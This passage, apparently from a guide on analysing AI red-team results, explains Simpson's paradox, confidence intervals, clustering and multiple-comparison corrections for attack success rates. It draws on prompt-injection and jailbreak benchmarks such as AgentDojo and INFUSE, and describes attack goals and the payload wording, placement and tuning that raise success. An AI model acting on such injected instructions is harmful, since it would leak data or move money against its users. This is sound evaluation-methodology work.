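A trial of treatments for kidney stones comes closer to the invented red-team example. Charig and colleagues, in *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi by open surgery, percutaneous nephrolithotomy* (1986), reported success in 273 of 350 patients after open surgery (78%) and in 289 of 350 after a less invasive operation through a small puncture (83%). Dai and Wang (2025), in *Simpson's Paradox with Any Given Number of Factors*, give the breakdown by size of stone:

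| Stone size | Open surgery | Puncture operation |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Open surgery did better for both small and large stones, but it was used mostly for large ones, which are harder to treat. Standardising both treatments to the mix of stone sizes among all 700 patients almost exactly swaps their overall success rates, to 83% for open surgery and 78% for the puncture operation. As in the previous example, the two groups had equal numbers of patients but different mixes of stone sizes.

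### When to pool and when to stratify

In the kidney-stone trial, most readers will trust the rates for each size of stone over the pooled rates, but stratifying, meaning comparing within groups, is not always right. In 1981 Lindley and Novick showed that the same table can justify opposite decisions, depending on what the groups are. If they are men and women, an analyst should use the comparison within each sex to judge whether a treatment works. The pooled comparison is the right one for choosing which variety of plant to grow when the groups are tall and short plants and variety affects height.

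*Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (Pearl, 2013) explains the difference with causal graphs. A patient's sex can be a confounder, while blood pressure measured after treatment can be a mediator, because the drug may change it. Both graphs can produce the same numbers, so no statistical test on the table can tell them apart. Pearl's rule, the back-door criterion, is to stratify by a variable if the treatment doesn't affect it and holding it fixed blocks every path that links treatment and outcome through a cause of the treatment.

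For a red team, the answer depends on why the payloads differ. If they differ by accident, for instance because the team already had a library of subtle coding payloads, the team should stratify by payload type and conclude that the customer-service agent is more vulnerable, provided that the attacks within each type are otherwise comparable.

Now suppose that a company assigns 40 testers to contexts at random and gives them all the same goal and number of attempts. The coding agent reads long files, where a subtle payload is easy to place. The customer-service agent reads short messages, so most testers fall back on blunt payloads. The results could match the invented table exactly, but here the context caused the difference in payloads. The pooled gap of 30 points estimates how much more often such attackers succeed against the coding agent. Stratifying by payload would exclude the biggest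 advantage the coding context gives them.

Pearl also tries to explain why reversals seem impossible. Lindley and Novick pointed out that a naive reading of some tables would recommend a treatment only for patients whose sex the doctor doesn't know. Pearl argues that people rightly find this absurd because they read the rates as effects. An action that makes an outcome more likely in every group must make it more likely overall, unless it also changes the relative sizes of the groups. Moving a fixed set of attacks from coding to customer service doesn't change the mix of payload types, so if every type succeeds more often there, the overall success rate must rise. If the testers move instead, they write a different mix of payloads, and the overall rate can fall even if every type succeeds more often.

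Dong, Cai and Zhao, in *Simpson's Paradox Beyond Confounding*, object to treating the paradox purely as a symptom of confounding, since some cases don't fit that explanation. The example with the testers is one such case, because random assignment rules out confounding between context and success, yet the order still reverses when the analyst divides the results by payload type.

Runs should never be grouped by a variable that depends on the outcome. Suppose attacks succeed in half of the runs in both coding and customer service. A security monitor flags every successful attack in both contexts, and in customer service it also flags half of the failed ones. Among flagged runs, the success rate is 100% in coding and 67% in customer service, although the context has no effect on success. Simpson's 1951 paper contains a similar example, in which two unrelated features of playing cards become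 associated once the cards are divided by marks that depend on both features. Simpson wrote that "it is the combined table" that gives the sensible answer.

Stratifying by more factors doesn't guarantee a better answer either. Dai and Wang prove that a conclusion can reverse with each additional factor, for any number of factors, and construct an example with three successive reversals. A red team that has stratified by payload type could in principle see the order of the contexts change again when it stratifies by attack goal, and once more when it adds the attacker's experience. The number of factors is therefore a poor guide to whether an analysis is finished. The team needs to be able to explain how it assigned attacks to contexts and which factors influenced that choice.

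### When the choice of mix decides the ranking

In the invented example, customer service had the higher success rate for both payload types, so any common mix would have ranked it as more vulnerable. An interaction can remove this security. Suppose that subtle payloads succeed 70% of the time in coding and 60% in customer service, while blunt ones succeed 10% of the time in coding and 30% in customer service. The standardised rates then depend on the mix:

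| Common mix | Coding | Customer service |
|---|---|---|
| 90% subtle, 10% blunt | 64% | 57% |
| 50% subtle, 50% blunt | 40% | 45% |
| 10% subtle, 90% blunt | 16% | 33% |

Both contexts have a 50% attack success rate when two thirds of the payloads are subtle. Coding is more vulnerable than customer service when the share of subtle payloads is higher than that, and less vulnerable when it is lower. Each ranking is correct for an attacker who uses the corresponding mix.

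Philosophers have disagreed about whether such an average counts as a causal effect. Cartwright (1979) held that a cause must raise the probability of its effect in every background situation, and by that standard neither context would make attacks more successful. Dupré (1984) accepted effects averaged over different situations, which Eells and Sober had called a "sorry excuse for a causal concept". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends Dupré's view because causal graphs give average effects a clear meaning. A red team has a good reason to choose a particular mix if it can forecast what real attackers will use. Without a forecast, the team can report the rates for each payload type and the share at which the ranking changes, so that readers can apply their own forecasts.

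### Reversal and masking in AI evaluations

An interaction can also hide a harmful change inside a good average, and researchers sometimes call this Simpson's paradox too. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three language models to show less gender bias and tested whether other biases changed. Their benchmark uses multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. Half are ambiguous, and the correct answer is "unknown" or similar. The other half give enough information to choose a person.

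After training, Mistral 7B's accuracy on questions about physical appearance rose by 6.45 points overall, but it fell by 11.02 points on ambiguous questions and rose by 25.13 points on unambiguous ones. The overall figure hides the decline on ambiguous questions, but this isn't a Simpson's reversal, which would require accuracy to move in one direction for both kinds of question and in the other direction overall. Paraschou and colleagues nevertheless say that their findings align with Simpson's paradox. Unequal mixes didn't hide the decline either, because ambiguous questions made up 51% of Mistral's valid answers before training and 50% afterwards. A developer who saw only the overall figure would miss that the model had become more willing to guess about people's appearance without evidence.

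Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) did find reversals in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, but these came from changes in measurement rather than from pooling. They ran eight jailbreak methods on three models with the same 50 harmful requests. Translating requests into less widely used languages ranked first, with a success rate of 96.0%, when the judge only looked for phrases of refusal, but last, at 2.7%, when a language model graded how specific and convincing the answers were. The researchers read 50 of the final responses from one model, Vicuna, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

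Changing the attack budget also reversed a ranking. On Vicuna, a method that repeatedly rewrites the request initially had a 64% success rate, compared with 32% for DeepInception, which wraps the request in fiction. The researchers then allowed DeepInception five responses per request instead of one and cut the rewriting method from five parallel searches to one. DeepInception's success rate rose to 66%, while the rewriting method's fell to 16%. The researchers ran each experiment once and do not claim that the differences are statistically significant.

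The order of the models, by contrast, was the same under all three of the study's judges. Averaged over the eight methods, attacks succeeded most often against Vicuna, then Qwen3, then Llama 2. Under any one judge, the design also ruled out a Simpson reversal between models across attack methods, because the study tested every model with every method on the same requests.

A less balanced test could easily have produced a reversal from the same success rates. As scored by the language-model judge, DeepInception succeeded on 30% of requests against Llama 2 and 32% against Vicuna, while translation succeeded on 2% and 6%. Suppose a team had used DeepInception for 90% of its tests on Llama 2 and translation for 90% of its tests on Vicuna, with the other method making up the rest. The expected overall success rates would have been about 27% for Llama 2 and 9% for Vicuna. Llama 2 would have appeared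 about three times as vulnerable as Vicuna, even though Vicuna was more vulnerable to both attacks.

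## Uncertainty in small and unequal categories

Splitting results by payload type makes a comparison fairer, but it leaves fewer attempts in each category. In the invented example of subtle and blunt payloads, the team made only 20 attempts with subtle payloads in customer service, and 70% succeeded. That result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 48% to 85%. Real studies have categories this small. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026), which tested attacks on healthcare agents, had 20 attacks in each cell of its per-model results. It calls those results "indicative only" because a 20% success rate would have an interval of roughly 8% to 42%.

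Both ranges are 95% confidence intervals. The 95% describes the method, meaning that if researchers repeated a study many times, about 95% of their intervals should contain the true rate. The share that actually do is called the method's coverage, and a 95% method with only 80% coverage is overconfident.

### Intervals for a single rate

Suppose a red team records 6 successes in 12 attempts against a coding agent (50%) and 12 in 60 against a customer-service agent (20%). We assume for now that the attempts are independent.

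The textbook interval, named after Abraham Wald, takes the observed rate $\hat p$ and adds and subtracts a multiple of its estimated standard error:

$$\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of attempts, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The formula assumes that observed rates follow a symmetrical bell curve around the true rate, and it uses the observed rate to estimate the width of that curve. Both steps are inaccurate for rates near 0 or 1. With one success in 12 attempts, the interval runs from −7% to 24%, although a negative success rate is impossible. With no successes in 12 attempts, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval contains only 0%, although 12 failures do not prove that attacks never work.

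The Wilson interval calculates the standard error from the true rate $p$ instead. It includes every value of $p$ that satisfies:

$$(\hat p - p)^2 \le z^2\,\frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

Solving this for $p$ gives the two ends of the interval:

$$\frac{n\hat p + z^2/2}{n+z^2} \pm \frac{z\sqrt{z^2+4n\hat p(1-\hat p)}}{2(n+z^2)}$$

*The Elliptically Optimal Confidence Interval* (Mohammed, 2026) shows that the ends of the interval always lie between 0 and 1. Because $z^2$ is about 4, the centre of the interval is the rate the team would have observed with about four extra attempts, half of them successful. These extra attempts pull the centre towards 50% in small samples and hardly change it in large ones.

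The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the bell curve. It includes every possible true rate except those that would give less than a 2.5% chance of a result at least as high as the observed one, or less than a 2.5% chance of one at least as low. Its coverage is never below 95%, but the interval is wider as a result.

A Beta-Bernoulli interval is Bayesian and starts from the assumption that every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After $s$ successes in $n$ attempts, the updated distribution for the rate is a Beta distribution with parameters $1+s$ and $1+n-s$, and the interval covers its middle 95%.

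| Method | 0 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0% to 0% | −7% to 24% | 22% to 78% |
| Wilson | 0% to 24% | 1% to 35% | 25% to 75% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 26% | 0.2% to 38% | 21% to 79% |
| Beta-Bernoulli | 0.2% to 25% | 2% to 36% | 25% to 75% |

For 12 successes in 60 attempts, the Wilson interval is 12% to 32%.

### How the methods perform in simulations

Researchers can measure coverage by simulation because they choose the true rate. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) drew 100 true success rates evenly from 0 to 1. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the bell curve in large samples.) For each rate, they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). Even with 100 questions, 95% Wald intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Wilson and Beta-Bernoulli intervals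 came close to their target coverage at every size, and the researchers recommend either.

This design favours the Beta-Bernoulli method, which assumes the same even spread of rates that the simulation used. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with other spreads, and found that the Bayesian intervals generally contained the true rate at least as often as the Wald interval did.

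Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested more extreme rates while developing the evalstats software package. The simulations used 12 true rates from 2% to 98%, with 2,000 samples for each combination of rate and sample size. Wald intervals covered the true rate 82.6% of the time on average, and 16.6% in the worst case. Wilson intervals averaged 95.3% and never fell below 90.8%. The gap was smaller on samples from real benchmarks, where coverage was 90.6% for Wald and 95.8% for Wilson.

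Extreme rates matter most for red teams. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, for instance, the rates for all three types of scenario were below 5%. Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for success-or-failure data and set evalstats to report no statistics below 15 observations, so it would report none for the 12 coding attempts in the example. Bowyer and colleagues deliberately name no safe sample size for the Wald interval, because a safe size would depend on the case and the alternatives are just as easy to use.

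### Intervals for a difference

A comparison of contexts needs an interval for the difference between two rates. Robert Newcombe's method builds one from the two Wilson intervals. If $\hat p_1$ is the higher rate, with Wilson limits $l_1$ and $u_1$, and $\hat p_2$ is the lower one, with limits $l_2$ and $u_2$, the interval runs from

$$(\hat p_1-\hat p_2) - \sqrt{(\hat p_1-l_1)^2+(u_2-\hat p_2)^2}$$

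to

$$(\hat p_1-\hat p_2) + \sqrt{(u_1-\hat p_1)^2+(\hat p_2-l_2)^2}$$

If 6 of 12 attempts succeed in coding and 12 of 60 succeed in customer service, the observed gap is 30 percentage points and the interval is about +3 to +56 points. The data favour a higher rate in coding, but the size of the difference is very uncertain. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 12 coding attempts, so even thousands more attempts in customer service would barely narrow the interval.

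The Wald interval for the same difference runs from a fraction of a point below zero to +60. Whether the interval includes zero therefore depends on the formula, which is a good reason not to give much weight to the lower limit.

Newcombe's method has had better coverage than Wald's. According to *Statistical Methods in Recent HIV Noninferiority Trials*, Newcombe compared 11 methods, mostly with samples of 5 to 50, and found that this one had better coverage than any of the simple methods. Mohammed calculated exact coverage for pairs of equal-sized samples. With 20 observations in each sample, coverage averaged 94.6% for Newcombe's interval and 93.4% for Wald's. With 45 in each, it averaged 94.9% and 94.3%. Mohammed didn't calculate coverage for samples as unequal as 12 and 60. Arawjo's tests of difference intervals don't address this case either, because they used only paired data, in which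 both conditions use the same test items.

### Why overlapping intervals don't settle the question

Overlapping error bars don't rule out a difference between two rates, though readers often assume they do. In the example, the Wilson intervals of 25–75% and 12–32% overlap, but the interval for the difference excludes zero.

The two checks combine the uncertainties differently. The coding interval extends 24.6 points below the observed rate, and the customer-service interval extends 11.8 points above its observed rate. The bars separate only if the gap between the rates exceeds the sum of these distances, 36.4 points. But a coding rate that is far too high and a customer-service rate that is far too low are unlikely to occur by chance in the same study. Newcombe's formula allows for this by taking the square root of the sum of the squared distances, which is 27.3 points. The observed gap of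 30 points falls between the two thresholds, so Newcombe's interval excludes zero even though the bars overlap. When two separate Wilson intervals don't overlap, Newcombe's interval always excludes zero, so the visual check errs only by missing differences.

Treating overlapping intervals as proof that two rates are equal is a worse mistake. *OTora* (2026) studied attacks meant to make agents waste effort without changing their answers. With 50 tasks per setting, one agent's accuracy on a shopping benchmark was 92% without the attack and 94% with it. The study reports that its overlapping intervals confirm that the attack preserves correctness "within the precision of our evaluation". That precision is low, since Newcombe's interval for the change in accuracy runs from −9 to +14 points if the two sets of results are treated as independent samples. To show that two rates are practically equal,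 a study has to state the largest difference that counts as negligible and then obtain an interval entirely within that limit.

### Repeated runs of the same scenario

The calculations so far assume 72 independent attempts. Suppose instead that the team built three coding scenarios and 15 customer-service scenarios, and ran each of them four times. The attempts would then be clustered by scenario. Some scenarios are easier to attack than others, so four runs of one scenario give less information than single runs of four different ones.

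The intraclass correlation, $\rho$, measures its strength. It is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between scenarios, as opposed to differences between runs of the same scenario. If each scenario has $m$ runs, the variance of the overall rate is larger than it would be for independent runs by a factor called the design effect:

$$\text{design effect} = 1+(m-1)\rho$$

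With four runs and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5. Dividing the number of attempts by 2.5 gives effective sample sizes of 4.8 in coding and 24 in customer service. With these sizes, the Wilson and Newcombe formulas give an approximate interval of −9 to +65 points for the difference. The observed rates haven't changed, but the data no longer rule out a higher success rate in customer service.

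A correlation of 0.5 is plausible for agents. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran two search-enabled models 64 times on each question in GAIA, a benchmark that requires tools and multi-step reasoning. The correlation ranged from 0.30 to 0.77, depending on the model and question difficulty. These were ordinary tasks, so a red team should estimate the correlation for its own attacks.

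Repeating the same scenarios raises the effective sample size only up to a limit, which is the number of scenarios divided by the correlation between runs of the same scenario. For the three coding scenarios that limit is six, even if the team runs each one a thousand times. Mustahsan and colleagues show that, for a fixed total number of runs, using as many different tasks as possible gives the lowest variance. In their example, which assumes that tasks differ much more than repeated runs do, 400 runs over 100 tasks give a standard error 68% lower than 400 runs over 10.

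Even an effective sample size of 4.8 is too high here, because three scenarios give only a rough estimate of how much scenarios vary. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, describes a further correction that shrinks the effective sample size when there are few clusters. In the example, this correction reduces the effective sample sizes to about 1 and 20 and widens the interval to roughly −20 to +76 points.

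Anglin tested such corrections on simulated texts grouped by author, as runs are grouped by scenario. With 5 to 50 authors, about 30 texts each and a true rate of 90%, intervals that ignored the clustering contained the true rate only about 65% of the time. Correcting for both the design effect and the number of authors raised this to close to 95%. The results are good evidence for making the corrections, but weaker evidence that they always work, because the simulations used a single level of correlation.

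A simpler and more cautious option is to count only the test items. *Performance of Cloud-Hosted Large Vision-Language Models on the Japanese National Examination* ran each model three times but used the number of questions as the sample size and counted the average number of correct answers as successes. In the example, this would give samples of 3 and 15, which amounts to assuming a correlation of 1.

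When scenarios have different numbers of runs, the team also has to decide how to weight them. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, defines both a rate that pools all attempts and a rate that gives every case equal weight. The two rates can differ widely. If attacks succeed in 90 of 100 runs of one scenario, and ten other scenarios have ten runs each with no successes, the pooled rate is 45% and the equally weighted rate is 8%.

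### Resampling whole scenarios

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty without a formula. The analyst draws a new sample from the data with replacement, so some items appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the rate. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of these rates forms the 95% interval. If the data are clustered, the analyst should draw whole scenarios with all their runs. The queries in *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents' memory, come from shared families, so the benchmark resamples cases, using 10,000 repetitions. *PACE* (2026), which evaluates a defence for agents that use tools, resamples groups of attacks that share a task.

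This method can't reveal variation that is absent from the sampled scenarios. Suppose attacks succeeded in two of the four runs of each of the three coding scenarios. Every resample would then have a success rate of exactly 50%, and the interval would have no width. If the scenarios had instead produced four, two and no successes, the observed rate would still be 50%, but the interval would run from 0% to 100%. This is because one resample in 27 would consist entirely of the scenario with no successes, and another one in 27 entirely of the scenario with four. Each has a probability of 3.7%, more than the 2.5% that the interval cuts off at either end.

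Anglin found that this kind of bootstrap had less than 90% coverage with fewer than 20 authors and about 30 texts each. Also resampling texts within each author and adding an artificial author with one success and one failure improved coverage, which reached 94.7% with 20 authors. Bowyer and colleagues obtained accurate coverage for clustered questions only with a Bayesian model that let the success rate vary between clusters. A team with three scenarios should build more of them before choosing among these methods.

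### When no attack succeeds

A clean result still sets an upper limit on the success rate. If the true rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent attempts all fail is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that would still give a clean result at least 5% of the time is:

$$p_{\max} = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

When all n attack attempts fail, the rule of three approximates the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate as 3/n. Twelve failed attempts with no successes rule out only rates above about 22% (the rule gives 25%), so they don't show that a context is safer than one with a 20% success rate.

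In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur asks how much a test that finds no harm should change someone's mind. The main example is a test of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a well-known set of harmful requests. If none of the 520 produces harm, the upper limit on the harm rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174. Kaur measures the strength of this evidence by comparing two hypotheses, a given harm rate and half that rate. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, the clean result makes the higher rate about 14 times less likely relative to the lower one. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the factor is only 1.3. A model with a true harm rate of 0.1% would pass the test 59% of the time.

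Kaur concludes that clean results on existing benchmarks can be good evidence about common harms but provide little evidence about rare ones. At a harm rate of 1%, a test needs 299 prompts to keep the chance of a false pass below 5%. At a rate of 0.1%, it needs 2,995.

All these figures assume independent trials, but prompts written from the same template tend to succeed or fail together. If the 520 prompts came in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, the design effect would be 3.4 and the effective sample about 153, which would raise the upper limit from 0.57% to about 2%. Kaur warns that an effective sample size is only a rough device here and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each family has its own harm rate. Under the same assumptions, that model gives an upper limit of about 1.2%. A test with no successes can't be used to estimate the correlation, because the outcomes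 don't vary within or between families. The analyst has to take the correlation from other tests or assume a cautious value.

If an expert runs an adaptive attack of 100 prompts, each based on the reply to the last, the whole attack is one trial in Kaur's terms. An independent repetition means starting again with a new attacker or random seed. Counting each prompt as a trial would make the sample look 100 times larger than it is.

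In Anthropic's test of Fable 5.1 as a coding agent, no attack succeeded in the 369 requests that the model answered itself. The rule of three would put the upper limit on the attack success rate at 0.8%, but that figure can mislead because the requests came from at most 40 scenarios and an attacker that adapted to earlier results. The requests were also not a random sample of the attacks, since they included only those that the safety filter had left to the model.

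### Why small categories fill both ends of a ranking

Suppose a report ranks 20 contexts, and attacks have a true success rate of 20% in every one. The team made 12 independent attempts in ten of the contexts and 60 in the other ten. The chance of an extreme result depends heavily on the number of attempts:

| Observed rate | One context, 12 attempts | One context, 60 attempts | At least one of ten, 12 attempts | At least one of ten, 60 attempts |
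|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% or more | 21% | 1% | 90% | 10% |
| 8% or less | 27% | 1% | 96% | 11% |

The top and bottom of the ranking will therefore usually be contexts with 12 attempts, although no context is more vulnerable than any other. A reader might look for reasons why the highest-ranked context is so dangerous and the lowest so safe, when both rates are extreme because the samples are small. If the team repeated the tests, both rates would probably move towards 20%.

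Reporting only contexts with a minimum number of attempts reduces the problem, but it can hide a small category that is dangerous. Showing an interval beside each rate is better, but it doesn't fully protect someone who picks out the highest rate after seeing the results. A 95% interval has 95% coverage only for a context chosen in advance.

### Correcting for many comparisons

Comparing every pair of 20 contexts takes 190 tests. If all the true rates are equal and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, these tests will produce 9.5 false differences on average. The usual corrections for this use p-values. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two true rates were equal.

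Holm's method limits the chance of even one false positive among all the comparisons to 5%. The analyst sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$ and so on, and stops at the first one that is too large. The Benjamini-Hochberg method instead aims to keep the expected share of false positives among the reported differences at or below 5%. It finds the largest rank $k$ at which the p-value is no more than $0.05k/m$, then accepts every difference up to that rank. Here are five invented p-values:

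| Rank | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.011 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 0.020 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| 4 | 0.035 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Holm's method accepts two differences and Benjamini-Hochberg accepts four.

In Arawjo's simulations with success-or-failure data and 3 to 20 conditions, Holm's method found the best condition significantly different from every other one 21.9% of the time, and Benjamini-Hochberg did so 26.0% of the time. When no conditions differed, false positives appeared in 2.3% of simulations with Holm's method and 2.5% with Benjamini-Hochberg. The methods aren't interchangeable, however, because when only some conditions differ, Benjamini-Hochberg can produce at least one false positive much more often than Holm's method. For comparing every pair in a small sample, Arawjo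 prefers Shaffer's procedure, a refinement of Holm's that detected slightly more differences.

The choice of correction for multiple comparisons depends on the consequences of a false positive. A red team choosing which contexts to test again can tolerate a few false leads, so Benjamini-Hochberg suits it. A report that names one context as more vulnerable than another should use Holm's method or Shaffer's. An ordinary test comparing 6 successes in 12 attempts with 12 in 60 gives a p-value of about 0.03. If this were the smallest p-value from the ten pairwise comparisons among five contexts, Holm's threshold would be 0.005, and the difference would not be statistically significant. None of these methods corrects for clustering that the original p-values ignored.

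Both methods also leave the estimates unchanged. A gap that survives correction is likely to be exaggerated, because gaps that chance has widened are more likely to survive. Partial pooling addresses this by moving each context's rate towards the average, with the largest adjustments for the smallest samples. For example, an analyst might believe that success rates vary around 25% across contexts and give that belief the weight of 16 earlier attempts, four of them successful. The coding estimate becomes 10 of 28, or 36%, and the customer-service estimate becomes 16 of 76, or 21%. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 15, mostly because the coding rate was based on so few attempts.

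A hierarchical model uses data from all the contexts to estimate the average attack success rate and how strongly to pull each context's rate towards it. This pull makes rankings less dependent on sample size, but it doesn't guarantee any particular rate of false positives. The model also assumes that, before seeing the results, the analyst has no reason to expect one context to be more vulnerable than another. That assumption is doubtful if the coding agent is the only one with a command line, and pulling its rate towards the average could hide a danger.

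## Benchmark results by category and differences in payload design

Most evidence that some kinds of work are riskier than others comes from individual benchmarks that break down attack success rates by task, domain or the place where the payload enters. A typical example is the gap between airline support and a hotel front desk in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*. These comparisons are usually fairer than comparing two separate red-team reports because the same researchers test the same models under similar rules in every category, but the payloads nearly always change with the category.

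### How payloads differ between categories

Benchmark designers write attacks that make sense in each setting. Their payloads can therefore differ in at least seven ways, shown here with invented examples:

| Feature | Coding payload | Customer-service payload |
|---|---|---|
| Attack goal | Leak a password | Issue a refund |
| Severity | Exposes a whole company | Costs the company $20 |
| Fit with the user's task | Changes the file the user wants fixed | Sends an unrelated email |
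| Placement | In a file the agent has to read | In an old message it may skip |
| Length | Half of a short file | One line in a long thread |
| Wording | Reads like project policy | Reads like an order from a stranger |
| Tuning effort | Revised over 100 trials | Written once |

Changing only the wording of an attack can shift its success rate by more than most published gaps between domains. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4o on the same attack goals in four wordings. Three succeeded in about 4% to 6% of cases, and the fourth in 48%. The paper also found that a version addressing the user by the wrong name succeeded 23% of the time, compared with 46% for a version that used no name.

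Tuning effort can matter just as much. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) used two automated methods to tune payloads for the same 80 pairs of user task and attack goal. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, one method's payloads succeeded 24.1% of the time and the other's 45.2%. A benchmark that used the weaker method for finance and the stronger one for coding could report a gap of about 21 percentage points for this model even if context had no effect.

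### AgentDojo's four suites

The first release of AgentDojo, from 2024, shows how much can change along with a category's name. It has four suites, each with its own tools, user tasks and attack goals. The designers paired every user task with every attack goal in the same suite, which gave 629 test cases:

| Suite | Tools | User tasks | Attack goals | Test cases | Example of an attack goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
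| Workspace | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 | Email a security code to the attacker |
| Slack (team chat) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 | Send a colleague a phishing link |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 | Book the most expensive hotel in Paris |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 | Send the attacker as much money as possible |

Against GPT-4o, attacks succeeded in 92% of the Slack cases, compared with 48% across all four suites. Debenedetti and colleagues used the same attack wording throughout, so wording can't explain the difference. They suggest that Slack's rate may be high because attackers control much of the text that its tools return.

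This explanation is plausible, but the paper does not test it by changing the attacker's share of the text while keeping the goals fixed. Slack's goals may also have been easier. Sharing a link takes a single action, whereas one Workspace goal is to steal a security code, and the paper reports that attacks with such unusually sensitive goals rarely succeeded. The 105 Slack cases also cover only five goals, so the 92% success rate is weak evidence about how often attacks with a different goal would succeed.

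One of the travel suite's seven goals never succeeded. It required the agent both to book an expensive hotel and to email the user's personal details to the attacker. The agent often did only one of these, which counted as a failure. If the designers had made them separate goals, the suite would probably have had a higher success rate with no change in the agent or its work.

In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested whether the order of the suites depends on where the payload is placed. They ran 13 models on all four suites and put exactly the same payload either in a tool's output or in the tool's description, which the agent reads before deciding what to use.

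| Suite | 13 models, tool output | 13 models, tool description | GPT-4o, tool output | GPT-4o, tool description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | 58.2% | 35.7% | 92.0% | 12.0% |
| Travel | 42.8% | 39.5% | 45.7% | 51.4% |
| Banking | 38.7% | 36.4% | 55.6% | 35.6% |
| Workspace | 10.2% | 14.4% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Slack was the easiest suite to attack when payloads were in tool outputs, with an average success rate 15 points above that of any other suite. When the same payloads were in tool descriptions, Slack came third, roughly level with banking. The success rate against GPT-4o in Slack fell from 92% to 12%. This model had only 25 Slack runs per placement, but chance is very unlikely to explain such a large drop.

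These results fit the idea that Slack's high rate is related to what its tools return. They don't confirm that the attacker's share of the text is responsible, because Sakib and colleagues added their own attacker-controlled tool and did not vary how much other text it returned.

The Workspace suite had the lowest average attack success rate in both placements, so placement doesn't explain its low rate. Its attack goals are a plausible explanation, since each suite has its own. Across the study's 6,830 attempts, models differed more in which attack goals worked on them than in which placement worked.

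According to Hofer and colleagues, AgentDojo had grown to more than 900 combinations of user task and attack goal by 2026. A recent attack success rate for one suite may therefore not be comparable with a 2024 rate for the suite of the same name.

### Variation between tasks in INFUSE

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 40 tasks and 56 attacks for agents that work through a command line. The researchers tested 19 models in 26,220 attack runs without added defences, and a language model judged the results. Average attack success rates ranged from 4.6% on an image-processing task to 51.6% on a technical-writing task.

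Attack success rates varied widely among tasks with the same label. The six tasks labeled "security" had rates from 8.5% to 49.1%. A smaller benchmark with only one or two of these tasks could have made security work look either safe or dangerous.

Nguyen and colleagues ran each attack only on tasks with a suitable place for it, since a payload written for a configuration file needs a task that has one. Each model therefore faced fewer than the 2,240 combinations that would have resulted from running every attack on every task. The mix of attacks also differs between tasks, and an attack that fits only one task has no overlap across tasks.

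The mix of models also differs between tasks, with each task's average based on 12 to 19 models and 314 to 742 runs. Attack success on individual models ranged from 3.2% to 41.9% across the benchmark, so a task's rate could change noticeably if a few models were missing. The researchers gave the available models equal weight and advise readers to consider the uneven coverage when comparing tasks.

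They also looked for features that might explain the highest rates. The five high-rate tasks they examined shared four features, including user instructions to read certain material and a need to explore before acting. They did not examine a matched group of low-rate tasks, where the same features may be just as common, so they present the list as a description and not as causes.

A per-task rate also depends on the software that connects the model to its tools. INFUSE uses a simple program that lets the agent run one shell command per turn. It also replayed combinations of model, task and attack that had succeeded in that program, using two popular coding tools, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 102 of the 456 replays (22.4%) succeeded. Some of these attacks would also have failed if repeated in the original program, because an attack that succeeded once may work only half of the time.

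### What the run-length correlations permit

Coding work often takes many steps, which could explain a high success rate in coding because long runs may give an attack more chances. INFUSE provides some evidence on this from the number of steps each model took on the same tasks when nobody attacked it. Across models, average run length had a correlation of about 0.50 with attack success, but within models the correlation was about 0.00.

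Attack success can rise with task length across models even if it doesn't within any one model. For example, attacks might succeed 10% of the time on a model that takes about 10 steps per task and 30% of the time on one that takes about 30 steps, even though neither model is easier to attack on its longer tasks than on its shorter ones.

The correlation across models suggests that a model that takes many steps in ordinary work will tend to have a higher attack success rate on this benchmark. This prediction is uncertain because the published comparison covers only 15 models. With so few, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.50 runs from about 0 to 0.8.

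A higher attack success rate among models that take more steps doesn't show that longer tasks make an agent easier to attack. Those models also differ in training and ability, which could affect how they respond to attacks. Epidemiologists call the mistake of inferring an effect on individuals from a pattern across groups the ecological fallacy.

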